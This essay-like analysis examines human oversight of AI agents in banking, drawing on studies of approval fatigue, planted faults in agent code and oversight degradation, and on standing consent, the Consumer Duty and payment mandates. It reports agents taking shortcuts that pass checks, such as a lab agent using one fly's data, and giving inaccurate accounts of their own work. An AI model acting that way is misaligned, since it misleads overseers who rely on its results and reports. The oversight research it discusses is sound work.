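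Someone may also have controlled her transfer beforehand by setting limits, and the argument against later review does not rule out that kind of control. But the bank's limits did not cover withdrawal charges, so nobody controlled that part of the transfer in advance, and the review came too late to prevent the loss.

The bank can therefore say that people control the agent's limits and can correct its future conduct, but a weekly review doesn't show that a person controlled the disputed transfer.

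### How far a fault spreads before someone stops it

Even as a way of controlling future transfers, review works only as fast as the bank can find a fault and act on it. Suppose that an update makes the agent ignore withdrawal charges, and that every move it makes then costs a customer £60. If the fault begins just after a weekly review, the number of moves it affects before the next one is:

40,000 ÷ 30 × 7 ≈ 9,300 moves

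At £60 per move, the fault would cost customers about £560,000. If it began at a random point in the week, it would affect half as many moves on average. Both figures assume the overseer notices the fault at the first review and stops the agent at once. If she missed it then, the worst case would double to about 18,700 moves.

Here is how the worst case changes under other arrangements.

| Arrangement | Faulty moves completed | Cost to customers |
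| --- | --- | --- |
| Weekly review | About 9,300 | £560,000 |
| Daily review | About 1,300 | £80,000 |
| Alarm that stops the agent within an hour | About 56 | £3,300 |
| Daily review, with every transfer held for a day before settlement | None | None |

Daily review cuts the exposure by a factor of seven without increasing the number of moves to check. But the overseer could not read 1,333 records a day, so she would have to rely on totals and samples. If the records showed the charges, the first few she read would reveal a fault that affected every move. A fault that occurred once in a thousand moves would affect only about nine moves a week, but she might not notice it for months.

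An alarm helps only if someone has chosen the right thing to measure. This fault would trigger an alarm on total withdrawal charges but not one on unusually large transfers. It also matters whether the alarm stops the agent or only notifies someone. If it emails the overseer at 2 a.m. and the overseer reads the email at 9 a.m., the agent will have made about 390 more faulty moves.

A delay before settlement, the point at which the payment becomes final, works differently because it gives the overseer back her causal power: she can cancel a held transfer before the customer loses anything. For a steady flow of transfers, the worst case is:

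moves completed = moves per day × (days between reviews + days to stop the agent − days held)

No faulty move gets through if the hold lasts at least as long as the wait for a review plus the time it takes to act. A one-day hold with a weekly review would let through six days of transfers, or 8,000 moves.

Holding transfers for a day costs customers some interest. If all 10,000 customers moved the full £5,000 a month and gained three percentage points on it, they would lose about £4,100 a month in total. With daily review alone, one fault could lead to £80,000 of charges, so adding the hold would pay for itself if it prevented one such fault every 19 months. The delay may not be worth it for a customer who would lose only pence from a bad transfer that the bank can easily reverse.

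These calculations also assume that the agent spreads its moves evenly over the month. If a rival bank raised its rate and the agent made 20,000 moves in one night, all of them would be complete before the daily review. An alarm with an hour's delay might be little better. A cap on moves per hour would still work, and so would a hold if the overseer could recognise the problem in such a large batch.

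### Managers don't approve everything either

It may seem unfair to ask so much of the bank, because managers have always controlled staff through limits and later checks. A branch manager doesn't approve everything her employees do. She gives them a remit, such as authority to refund up to £500, and auditors review some of their work months later. Few people would say she has lost control of the branch, so a remit and an audit may seem to be enough for an agent too.

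Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar dispute about autonomous weapons. Asaro, a critic of these weapons, argued that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. Roorda replied that commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures before they deploy a weapon, even if nobody takes part in the attack itself. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person doesn't have to be close to an attack in time or space to control it. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a commander can follow them without understanding the weapon or feeling responsible for what it does.

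A branch manager needs to worry less about this, because her employees use their own judgement within the remit. An employee about to spend £60 of a customer's money to earn the customer £2 would probably stop, even if no rule mentioned withdrawal charges, because she shares ordinary ideas about what it means to help a customer. The employee can also understand what she is doing and that others may blame her for it, so tracing can lead back to her without involving the manager.

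The manager can also question the employee, who may remember a phone call, explain what she misunderstood, or admit that she never checked the terms. An agent can explain its actions too, but the bank would have to check the explanation against independent records, as it would with the reasons the agent gives before a transfer.

The agent's speed also lets it repeat a mistake many more times than an employee could. If each transfer took an employee ten minutes, the agent's monthly work would occupy about 40 people. One employee who misunderstood withdrawal charges would make about 230 bad transfers in a week, unless a colleague corrected her sooner. The agent would make 9,300 in the same week, and it would have no colleague who understood the rule differently.

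These differences are matters of degree. Employees who earn a bonus for each sale may all share the same bad habits, and people also invent reasons for what they have done. A capable AI model might flag the £60 charge without a specific rule. So the comparison with managers shows that control through limits and audits is possible, but a bank that replaces its staff with an agent has to make up for what the staff contributed. A cap on transfers per hour would bring the agent closer to human speed. The employee who would have stopped at the £60 charge is much harder to replace, because the bank would need evidence that the agent responds to the same reasons she did, including in situations that nobody thought to write a rule for.

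## What people catch when they approve and when they review

When a bank stops requiring people to approve its AI agent's actions, how much protection it loses depends on what those people were catching. If they approved nearly everything without reading it, later review needs to catch only a few problems to do as well. The best evidence comes from software development, because programmers were the first to use AI agents in large numbers.

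### Approving one command at a time

Claude Code is an agent from the AI company Anthropic that writes, edits and runs software. By default, it originally showed users a permission prompt before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of these prompts and describes the result as "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97%. Neither post reports how many prompts Anthropic counted, and the increase could come from different users or a better agent as easily as from growing carelessness.

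A high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. If 97 commands in 100 are harmless, a perfect reviewer will approve 97 of them. To find out whether people notice the other three, researchers have to know which commands are harmful.

To test whether people catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in the session, but about 5% did after they had answered 50 or more prompts.

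The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so they had no files of their own to lose. A developer might look harder at a command that could delete a month's work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, which may have made them more careful than usual. It is also unclear from the post whether testers were randomly assigned to see the command late. If not, those who had got through 50 prompts may have been people who clicked through quickly from the start.

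Anthropic is also reporting on its own product. The post announces that an automated check will replace most permission prompts, and a low score for human reviewers helps justify that change. The company reports that among real-world sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June 2026, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. But an AI model graded the harm, and the percentages cover only flagged sessions, so they don't show how often approval fails in ordinary work.

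Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of this difference must arise because a plan contains more to disagree with than a command to list some files. A rejected plan also isn't necessarily faulty. But users see a plan before the work starts, and it shows them where the work is heading, while a permission request interrupts work already under way.

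This suggests that instead of making four separate requests a month, the bank's savings agent could ask each customer to approve a plan for the next three months, listing the accounts it would use, their notice periods and any charges. The customer would then see a £60 charge next to the £2 of expected interest.

The fall from 17% to 5% matters little for that customer, who at four requests a month would take more than a year to answer 50. It matters more for a bank employee who approves transfers all day, because at one a minute she would reach 50 within the first hour.

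### Approving less and interrupting more

Many users stop approving individual actions once they know the agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. Among those with about 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%.

The same study found that newer users, with around 10 sessions, interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, while more experienced users did so in around 9%. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops, and a session can contain many turns. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, and now let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

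Anthropic gives two other possible explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. Claude Code also asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to change a setting they never wanted.

A third possibility is that users changed how they correct the agent. A user who approves each step can correct it by refusing a prompt. Once she turns the prompts off, she has to interrupt it instead, so interruptions could rise even if she makes fewer corrections overall. Heavy users may also have supervised differently from others since their first week. The study covered people who signed up after 19 September 2025 and came out the following February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions was averaging about five a day.

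Many interruptions have little to do with catching mistakes. In a sample of 500,000, users gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7%, users already had enough help to continue on their own. Claude itself classified the reasons, so these shares are approximate.

The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports in a heading on the same study that experienced users "don't intervene much more often". The increase from 5% to 9% nearly doubles the rate and adds four interventions per hundred turns. These figures don't show how many mistakes users missed, because nobody knows how many there were.

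### Reviewing finished work

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured what people miss by planting faults in a coding agent's work. They asked 36 people with at least basic Python programming skills to complete six short tasks with the agent. In two tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and a comment explained the problem. In the remaining two, it had a silent fault, which broke a requirement but still passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

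In one task, the agent wrote code to calculate a member's balance, but the code didn't subtract refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error. A test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it, because the balance should be zero.

Participants fixed the silent fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%), excluding one task with no usable result. Success ranged from 8% on the hardest task to 75% on the refund task, so the average depends on which faults the researchers chose. The researchers also traced how far each participant got.

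| How far the participant got | Tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Relied on the automatic checks alone | 6 |
| Checked further, but only in a general way | 23 |
| Tested for a plausible problem, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the fault but didn't fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the fault | 28 |

Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three meanings of oversight. Behavioural oversight is what a person visibly does to check the work, perceived oversight is how careful and successful they think they have been, and effective oversight is whether they find and fix the fault. Participants did more than the compulsory check in 65 of the 71 tasks, so behavioural oversight was common. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed the fault, they still rated their confidence that the work met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

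Participants were only slightly more confident when they had fixed the fault. Their ratings of their own thoroughness were more useful, but only when the researchers compared ratings from the same person. Among the 16 participants who caught one silent fault and missed the other, the average rating was almost a point higher for the task where they caught the fault. A bank would learn little from one overseer rating her thoroughness 5 and another rating hers 3, but it might learn something if the first overseer's rating fell to 3.

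Typing speed and cursor movement also did not distinguish people who fixed the fault from those who missed it, and measures of eye movement and heart rate were not reliable either. People who fixed the fault spent a larger share of their time not typing, possibly because they were reading or thinking. They also took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 for those who missed it, though some of the extra time must have been spent on the repair.

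Knowledge of the work mattered more than familiarity with agents. Beginners in Python fixed 17% of silent faults and advanced programmers fixed 57%, although the groups had only six and seven people. People who often delegated work to AI agents did no better than those who rarely did.

Feedback may also help. After the first three tasks, participants saw which of their solutions had failed, and the share of silent faults they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. They were no more likely to check, but their checks were better targeted. Practice could explain some of the improvement.

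The effect of seeing the agent fail may fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. If the result holds, a reviewer could become less vigilant after a single success, and with a savings agent that is usually right, she would see thousands of successes between failures.

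The 39% and 13.6% figures do not show that review works better than approval, because none of these studies gave the same faults to one group that approved each action and another that reviewed the results. The tasks also differed. Anthropic's testers had to notice one dangerous command in the middle of other work, while the participants in *Looks Fine to Me* had a whole function to examine and the tools to test it. Those participants were checking code before they handed it over, so a fault they caught had not yet harmed anyone. A bank's weekly review would find the same fault after it had harmed customers.

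The two experiments show that approval is a weaker standard than it sounds. Review can miss most faults and still do no worse than approval did in Anthropic's test.

### What experienced developers do instead of reading everything

Short experiments can't show how people organise oversight in their own jobs. In July and August 2025, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 developers who used coding agents at work, most of them daily. Their paper, *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), identifies four kinds of oversight work, which have rough counterparts at the bank.

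| Kind of work | What developers do | What makes it hard | At the bank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A priori control | Set permissions and standing instructions before assigning a task | They know little about how the agent works, and it may ignore instructions | Writing the agreed limits |
| Co-planning | Draft a plan with the agent and split the work into small parts | They can't tell how much detail the agent needs | Asking a customer when she will need her money |
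| Real-time monitoring | Watch the agent work and stop it if it goes wrong | Its account of what it is doing can be wrong | Watching transfers on a dashboard |
| Post hoc review | Read, test and correct the finished work | They didn't write it, and each correction may require another full review | Checking the week's transfers |

The developers rarely monitored their agents in real time. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this is because the developers assigned small tasks, which finished quickly and were easier to check afterwards. The developers talked most about reviewing finished work, but the success of these reviews depended partly on how well they had divided up the work beforehand.

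They also took shortcuts. Some assumed the agent had done what its plan described, so they trusted the result if the plan was sensible. That assumption would be wrong at the bank if the savings agent planned to compare charges but never looked them up. Others treated passing tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. Anyone relying on that would have missed every silent fault in *Looks Fine to Me*, since all of them passed the tests.

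Some of this was a reasonable way to save effort. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues relied on him to know exactly how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes whose design didn't matter. This is what selective supervision would look like, but the interviews can't show whether these developers checked the right things, because the study didn't count the problems they missed. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. All 17 were experienced users, so less practised overseers may find the work harder.

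### A correct result from the wrong method

Sometimes a reviewer can't find the fault in the result. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh for the research institute Data & Society, describes such a case from a computational biology laboratory. The report draws on fieldwork with a team that tests how well agents do ordinary laboratory tasks.

One task asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. The agent used one fly's data to represent the whole group, when it should have calculated an average speed for each fly and then averaged those speeds. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer fell within the permitted margin and the agent passed. The lead researcher, who called the result "numerically right but methodologically wrong", found the shortcut only when the team went through the agent's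 steps.

A reviewer who checked only whether customers earned more interest would miss the savings agent's shortcut of ignoring charges. To catch it, she would have to look at how the agent chose the accounts.

Another error in the laboratory arose because the programming language Python numbers the first item in a list 0, while MATLAB numbers it 1. An agent that moves data between them can shift every label by one frame of video. The program still runs without errors and the graph looks plausible, but each label describes the wrong moment. A bank could have the same problem if its lists of accounts and charges were misaligned by one row, so that the agent matched each account with an adjacent account's charge.

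Reading the full record is rarely practical. Passi and Singh cite a test in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages, or 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of American presidents. If the savings agent's record of each transfer were only a hundredth as long, the overseer would still have nearly three million words to read every month.

The laboratory's lead researcher used a simpler check for a task about how flies walk. He plotted the positions of a left and a right leg, which should move in opposite directions, so he could quickly see if something was badly wrong. The bank could plot total withdrawal charges against the extra interest customers earn. If charges rose and interest didn't, the overseer would know what to investigate. But such a graph won't show faults that leave its pattern unchanged. For example, the leg positions would still alternate if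 every label were off by one frame.

Passi and Singh derive four components of effective oversight from cases like these. People need knowledge of what the system can and can't do, observation of its actions, control over its behaviour, and timely intervention when it fails. These overlap with Sterz and colleagues' conditions for an individual overseer, but Passi and Singh stress that intervention depends on the other three. They find that companies that build agents tend to provide intervention first, since a confirmation prompt is easier to add than a usable account of what the agent has done. As a result, overseers can stop the agent but have no good way to tell when they should.

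The fieldwork gives detailed examples but no failure rate. The reviewers also worked in unusually good conditions, because finding the agents' faults was the team's job. A bank employee with a weekly target for completed reviews might never have opened the record of the fly that passed.

### Does overseeing an agent make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, argues that the problem gets worse over time because "oversight degrades the overseer". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* builds the case in four steps:

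1. People who answer prompt after prompt become tired and stop reading closely.
2. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's suggestion even when it is wrong, makes them less likely to object. Seeing the agent's answer before forming their own view adds to this.
3. They do less of the underlying work themselves, so they lose the skill they need to spot a mistake. Lisanne Bainbridge described this irony of automation in 1983: the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare moment when it fails.
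4. If developers then train agents on users' approvals, tired users will reward output that is easy to wave through, and later agents will produce more of it.

Some steps have better support than others. Anthropic's experiment fits the first, at least within a session. The paper's evidence for the loss of skill comes partly from people's own accounts and from studies of other tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The paper raises the training loop as a possibility but gives no example of an agent that has gone through it. The evidence is also not fully independent, since Samir Passi co-wrote this paper, the interview study with developers and the laboratory study.

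One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes a series of actions that she has to follow as they happen. It adds that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. These are reasons to expect slow adaptation, but they don't show that people fail to adapt.

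Anthropic's February study supports a more favourable reading, that experienced users have learned which actions need their attention. On this view, a developer who stops approving routine commands but questions the plan is supervising better than before. Anthropic therefore opposes rules that would require a person to approve every action, and wants regulators to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in when it matters. The company has data to support that conclusion, but it also has a commercial interest in it, because it sells agents that are more useful when they run without interruption.

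Both readings predict that people will approve more quickly and check routine work less, but they differ on what happens when something serious goes wrong. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* lists several signs of declining oversight, each of which would look different if overseers were only being selective about what they check.

| What to measure | If overseers are wearing out | If they are choosing where to look |
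| --- | --- | --- |
| Planted faults, some trivial and some serious | They miss more of both over time | They miss trivial faults but keep catching serious ones |
| Review time | It falls even as the work becomes more complex | It falls for routine work and rises for risky work |
| Rejections and corrections | They fall although the agent makes as many mistakes | They concentrate on the agent's real mistakes |
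| Requests for more information | They stop even when the stakes rise | They become more common when the stakes rise |

Planting faults would be the most informative test, because researchers would know how many there were and how serious they were. Counts of interventions are much harder to interpret. Average interventions by Anthropic staff fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff may have intervened less because they had grown complacent or because the agent needed less help.

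Researchers would also have to follow the same people for months, because comparing new users with experienced ones can't separate the effect of experience from earlier differences between the two groups. They would need to place the faults at random so that tired reviewers didn't get the harder ones.

The results so far don't settle the question. Anthropic's testers refused a clearly dangerous command less often as their sessions went on, which is hard to explain as a sensible choice about where to direct their attention. But the decline may reflect fatigue that would disappear after a night's sleep. *Looks Fine to Me* found that frequent users of agents were neither better nor worse than other participants at fixing silent faults. This doesn't support the idea that practice with agents makes people better or worse supervisors, but with 36 participants the study could easily have missed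 a modest effect in either direction.

### From code to savings and benefits

Programmers have an advantage over most overseers because they can run the code and see whether it works. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's output may take considerable effort in law, medicine or finance. Anthropic's data come overwhelmingly from software work. Even in its wider sample of agents, software accounted for nearly half of all actions and finance for at most a few percent.

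The catch rates therefore shouldn't be applied to a bank. If an overseer reviewed 100 transfers that each cost a customer £60, there is no basis for predicting that she would find 39 of them. She might find all of them if her screen showed the charge in red, and none if it didn't show charges.

In some ways her work is easier than a programmer's. The savings agent's transfers are similar, so software can add up their charges, but each piece of code may be wrong in a different way. Oversight may also be her only job, while a programmer who gets a permission prompt is usually trying to finish something else.

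An overseer at a bank can't run a test to find out whether a customer needed £2,000 on Thursday, because the bank's records don't show it. A developer may have to repair a fault he misses, but an overseer who misses a charge loses nothing unless the bank holds her to account.

Public services can have the same problem with higher stakes. Suppose a council uses an agent to stop housing support when a tenant's income passes a threshold. The official who reviews its decisions sees a payslip above the threshold and a correct calculation. The file doesn't show that the payslip included a one-off payment of back pay, and only the tenant could have told her. She could review the file carefully, feel confident and still be wrong.

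The ways oversight fails seem likely to carry over from coding to other work, since little about them depends on code. People who see a long run of acceptable results have less reason to look closely at the next one. They also tend to trust a passed check without asking what it covers. Tests on the work of bank staff or officials would be needed to find out how quickly they start to review this way and how many faults they then miss.

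## Consent given in advance

Standing consent means that a person agrees once to a class of future actions instead of agreeing to each one. For example, a bank customer accepted limits on a savings agent's transfers in the spring, so the bank makes about 48 transfers a year for her without asking about each one. She knows when she will need her savings, even if the bank's overseer doesn't, but she agreed to the transfers months before the agent chose them.

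Consent usually counts as valid if the person had the relevant information, agreed to something specific, was free to refuse, and can change her mind. UK data-protection law sets similar conditions and also requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it. Consent to one transfer can meet all four conditions fairly easily, but each is harder to meet when the consent covers a year of transfers that nobody has chosen yet.

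In the spring, the bank can tell the customer how the agent picks accounts, but not which one it will pick in November, because November's rates don't exist yet. If she had been told that the agent compares interest rates and ignores withdrawal charges, she could have predicted the £60 charge. A list of the best accounts at the time would not have helped her do that. If the bank knew the agent ignored withdrawal charges and didn't tell her, her consent was uninformed from the first day.

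**Specificity.** Consent can cover a large class of actions and still be specific, as long as the person giving it can tell which actions are included. "Up to £2,000" is specific because anyone can tell whether a transfer is within the limit. "When it benefits you" is not, because two sensible people could disagree about whether a transfer that costs £60 and pays for itself in three years qualifies.

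**Freedom.** If the bank paid 4% interest to customers who turned the agent on and 1% to the rest, refusing would cost her £45 a year on a balance of £1,500. That looks like an ordinary commercial offer. Her choice would be less free if every bank did the same, or if the agent had replaced the branch and the phone line. Mills warns that people who can't or won't use AI could get worse service if markets become "AI-first by default". He also describes deceptive design tailored to one person, in which a firm learns which prompts and defaults work on that person. If the bank knew that she accepted any highlighted option when she was using the app late at night, it could get her agreement without persuading her.

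**Withdrawal.** If she withdraws her consent on Tuesday morning, she prevents Tuesday night's transfer, but Monday's £2,000 stays in an account that requires a week's notice. Other firms may also hold her permission. Mills expects revocation to be inconsistent while each platform sets its own rules for verifying agents, so she might stop the agent in one app while another firm continues to accept its instructions.

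### Her words, her understanding and her wishes

Even if her consent to the limits was valid, someone still has to decide whether it covered a particular transfer. They could ask whether the transfer fit the words she agreed to, what she understood them to mean, or what she would have wanted. In the case of the £60 charge for £2 of interest, the answer depends on which question they ask.

The terms as written allowed the transfer, since the agent kept to every limit. If the bank had promised "more interest after any charges", the same transfer would have broken the terms, so whether it was allowed depends on how the bank drafted them.

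She probably didn't understand that she was agreeing to this transfer. Someone who reads "we'll move your savings to better rates" would expect to end up better off. She opened the old account herself, so she may have known about the charge and assumed the agent would check it. The bank can't know what she understood, but it can show the sign-up screen to 100 other customers and ask whether the agent would make this transfer. If 80 say no, the screen gave most people the wrong idea.

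The transfer was almost certainly outside her wishes, because the charge far outweighed the gain. The evidence here is harder to interpret, since people who have lost money tend to say they would have refused. It helps to judge her wishes by the facts available on the night, including the charge, which the agent could have looked up before it moved the money. If the new bank had instead cut its rate a week later, she might be just as annoyed, but she could still have wanted the transfer when it happened.

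The answers also come apart in other cases.

| Transfer | Within the words? | Within her understanding? | Within her wishes? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| £1,500 from 1% to 4%, no charges or notice | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| £2,000 from 4.0% to 4.1%, with a £60 charge | Yes | Probably not | No |
| £1,500 into a notice account, when she needs it on Thursday | Yes | Only if she knew the agent used notice accounts | No |
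| £2,100 from 1% to 4%, no charges or notice | No | No | Probably |

The last transfer would earn her £63 a year, and she might thank the bank for it. But if the bank could exceed a limit whenever it believed she would approve, the limit would no longer protect her when that belief was wrong.

A customer's understanding of what she agreed to is a more workable standard for deciding whether a bank may rely on her consent than either the wording of the agreement or her wishes. Her understanding depends mostly on what the bank told her, which the bank controls and can test. Relying on the wording alone would give banks a reason to write agreements as broadly as possible. If her wishes decided the matter, she could disown any transfer that turned out badly, so no bank could rely on standing consent. Her wishes still matter for judging whether the agent does its job.

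### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty covers much more than the words of an agreement. Firms must design products that meet customers' needs, give fair value, provide support, and communicate so that customers can make timely and properly informed decisions. If a bank can show only that the £60 transfer was within its terms, it has shown little of what the Duty requires.

Mills thinks consent and understanding already become harder to show when the customer is an approver. When she is an observer, he describes her understanding as uncertain and concludes that the "existing consent model may be insufficient", because she consents once while AI may make thousands of small decisions over time. The savings agent makes only 48 decisions a year for each customer, but the customer still sees none of them beforehand.

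Respondents to the Review wanted the FCA to explain how consent can remain meaningful when a system acts continuously. Mills wants the FCA to consider a framework for agents with minimum conditions, including valid instructions, a link to the customer's identity, and a mandate whose scope, limits and revocation a firm can verify.

Mills gives four ways to develop the framework: a protocol for firms that build agents, standards within Open Finance, work with international bodies, or a protocol shared across UK regulators. He prefers Open Finance, the FCA's programme for letting customers share their financial data between firms, because its standards could reach many markets. But agents may be managing people's savings and insurance before those standards exist.

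Under such a framework, Mills writes, the bank would have to show that each action falls within a "valid, live and properly scoped delegation of authority". That would establish whether the wording of the delegation covered a transfer and still applied that night, but not what the customer understood. Mills comes closer to addressing her wishes when he discusses "goal data", the information that determines what an agent is trying to achieve and for whom. He notes that consumers often have several goals and may not state them. If the data is wrong, he warns, the agent will "pursue the wrong objective competently", as happened with the £60 transfer.

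### What people say they would accept

For the Review, the research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with a day-to-day bank account, which 98% of adults have. According to the FCA's *AI Consumer Research* (2026), the survey ran online in April 2026, with quotas for characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity and region. Each person saw one of five imaginary services in three versions. In the first version, the AI only made recommendations. In the second, it could act but asked permission each time. In the third, it acted alone on instructions set in advance and told the customer afterwards.

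The table shows how many people would definitely or probably use each version.

| Service | AI recommends | AI asks each time | AI acts alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All five services | 36% | 30% | 20% |
| Managing insurance | 46% | 39% | 24% |
| Saving and investing | 34% | 28% | 20% |
| Moving money between accounts | 24% | 21% | 16% |

The savings agent falls between the last two rows. Moving money was the least popular service even when the AI only gave advice, so losing the chance to approve doesn't fully explain people's reluctance. Across all five services, 4% would definitely use the version that acts alone and 41% definitely would not.

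The answers are about services that nobody had tried. Everyone also saw the versions in the same order, so some people may have rated the last one lower by comparison with the milder ones before it.

People also wanted different things from an AI that acts alone. Saving time was the strongest predictor of willingness to use the first two versions of the service, but for the third it ranked seventh out of eight, behind less stress, fewer mistakes and protection from scams. Yet more people expected the third version to increase the chance of a mistake than to reduce it, by 13 percentage points. For the version that only makes recommendations, more people expected a reduction than an increase, by 20 points.

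One part of the survey bears directly on informed consent. Yonder asked what people could do if they took investment advice from a general-purpose tool such as ChatGPT and something went wrong. Only 40% knew that none of the formal routes listed would apply. People who already used AI for their finances were more likely to be mistaken, with 41% choosing at least one route that doesn't exist, compared with 21% of everyone surveyed.

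The FCA also compared two groups of people who use AI at least monthly. One group trusted it to avoid misleading them or to admit when it didn't know something, and the other did not. In the trusting group, 51% would use AI that acts alone, compared with 21% of the sceptical group. The trusting group was also more likely to believe they could complain through a formal route if the AI's advice went wrong (39% compared with 18%). The people more willing to give standing consent were therefore more likely to be mistaken about whether they could complain this way. However, the question was about a general-purpose chatbot, and customers can complain to a bank about the bank's own agent.

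Mills also reports on eight focus groups held in London and Leeds in March. One participant had noticed that broad wording could work against a customer, and wondered whether, if the AI lost a lot of money, it would turn out that "you signed this secret waiver".

### Mandates already in use

Wealth managers have long worked under discretionary mandates, in which a client consents in advance to the manager buying and selling investments without asking her each time. The mandate may say little about which shares to buy, but the manager has to find out about the client's aims, finances and tolerance for loss, and choose investments that suit them. The mandate doesn't have to anticipate everything, because the client relies on the manager's duty to exercise judgement. The savings agent is similarly free to choose accounts, but nobody has asked the customer when she will need her money.

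Variable recurring payments are closer to the savings agent in form. Open banking lets other companies connect to a customer's account with her permission, and she can use it to authorise a series of payments with a maximum for each payment and for each period. A common use is "sweeping" money between her own accounts, for example to avoid an overdraft. These payments can continue for months after one approval, so Mills seems to go too far in arguing that open banking's consent model requires a person to click "approve" and so can't accommodate an agent that acts over days or weeks. But the caps control only how money leaves an account, not how an agent chooses between two savings products, and Mills is right that the UK has no standard way to delegate that wider range of decisions.

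Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is a set of technical rules for agents that buy things. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a purchase made while the user is away works like this:

1. The agent works out what the user wants and drafts two "open" mandates, one with limits on the purchase and one with limits on the payment.
2. The user approves them on a "trusted surface", a screen that runs on ordinary predictable code with no language model involved.
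3. When the agent finds something to buy, it signs "closed" mandates for that exact basket and payment.
4. The seller and the company that supplies the payment credentials check the closed mandates against the user's limits, also with predictable code, and the parties issue receipts.

The signed mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute. An earlier version of AP2 called the advance agreement an "intent mandate" and the approval of a particular basket a "cart mandate". These names made it clearer that a user who signs an intent mandate has not seen what she will buy.

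The agent drafts the limits that the user signs. If it misunderstands her, the draft will contain the mistake, and the trusted surface protects her only if she reads carefully enough to notice. Some versions of the process don't require her signature. A seller may instead rely on an approved agent provider to vouch for her agreement, which is weaker evidence of what she accepted.

AP2 also suits one-off tasks better than continuous management. The specification recommends that open mandates expire as soon as the task allows, and it restricts their reuse so that an agent can't approve several different purchases with one mandate. A savings agent has no final purchase after which its authority should end. Developers can add new kinds of limit if they define how software should check them. They could write a limit on withdrawal charges, but a condition like "only if it suits her plans" would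 be much harder to write.

AP2's developers are still standardising the protocol through working groups at FIDO, an industry body best known for secure sign-in standards.

### A record of a payment is not proof of consent

UK payment law already allows a customer to authorise a series of payments in advance. It also limits what a bank can prove from its own records. If a customer denies authorising a payment, *The Payment Services Regulations 2017* require the provider to prove that it authenticated the payment, recorded it accurately and entered it in its accounts, and that no technical fault affected the payment.

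Even then, a record that someone used a payment instrument, such as a card or an agreed sign-in procedure, does not necessarily prove that the customer authorised the payment. Authentication shows that someone used the right credentials, while authorisation means that the customer consented. If a thief uses a customer's card and PIN, the bank's record may be accurate and she may still not have authorised the payment. A bank that accuses her of fraud or gross negligence has to supply evidence.

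EU law has taken the same approach. Better Regulation, a legal information service, reproduces national rules that are based on the EU's second payment services directive and have almost identical wording. The EU has been preparing legislation to replace that directive, and Mills reports that it is also addressing how agents get authority to pay. He thinks existing payment rules in general are written for human approvers and are not yet ready for agents.

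If the savings agent's credentials count as a payment instrument, a log showing that it moved £2,000 wouldn't necessarily prove that the customer had authorised the transfer, though it may still be persuasive alongside other evidence. The bank would also want her signed limits, evidence that they were still in force that night, and a record of the checks against them. Larger businesses have less protection, since they can agree with their provider that the evidence rule won't apply.

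Payment law may not help the customer much with the £60 transfer. She agreed to a series of transfers and this one was within the agreed terms, so the bank could argue that she authorised it. Her stronger complaint is that the bank led her to expect something else, which falls under the Consumer Duty. Who should then repay her is a separate question of liability.

### Is this any different from a direct debit?

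Standing consent is already familiar from direct debits. A customer lets her energy supplier collect money every month, often in varying amounts, and hardly anyone thinks her consent is flawed because she doesn't approve each bill. If that is acceptable, it may seem odd to worry about an AI agent that moves money between her own accounts.

But a direct debit has a fixed payee and a known purpose. The supplier may take too much, but it can't use her permission to send the money to someone else. She can also judge the amount, because she knows roughly how much energy she used. The savings agent decides where her money goes and whether there is a good reason to move it. To judge one of its transfers, she would have to compare the terms of two accounts, one of which she may never have heard of.

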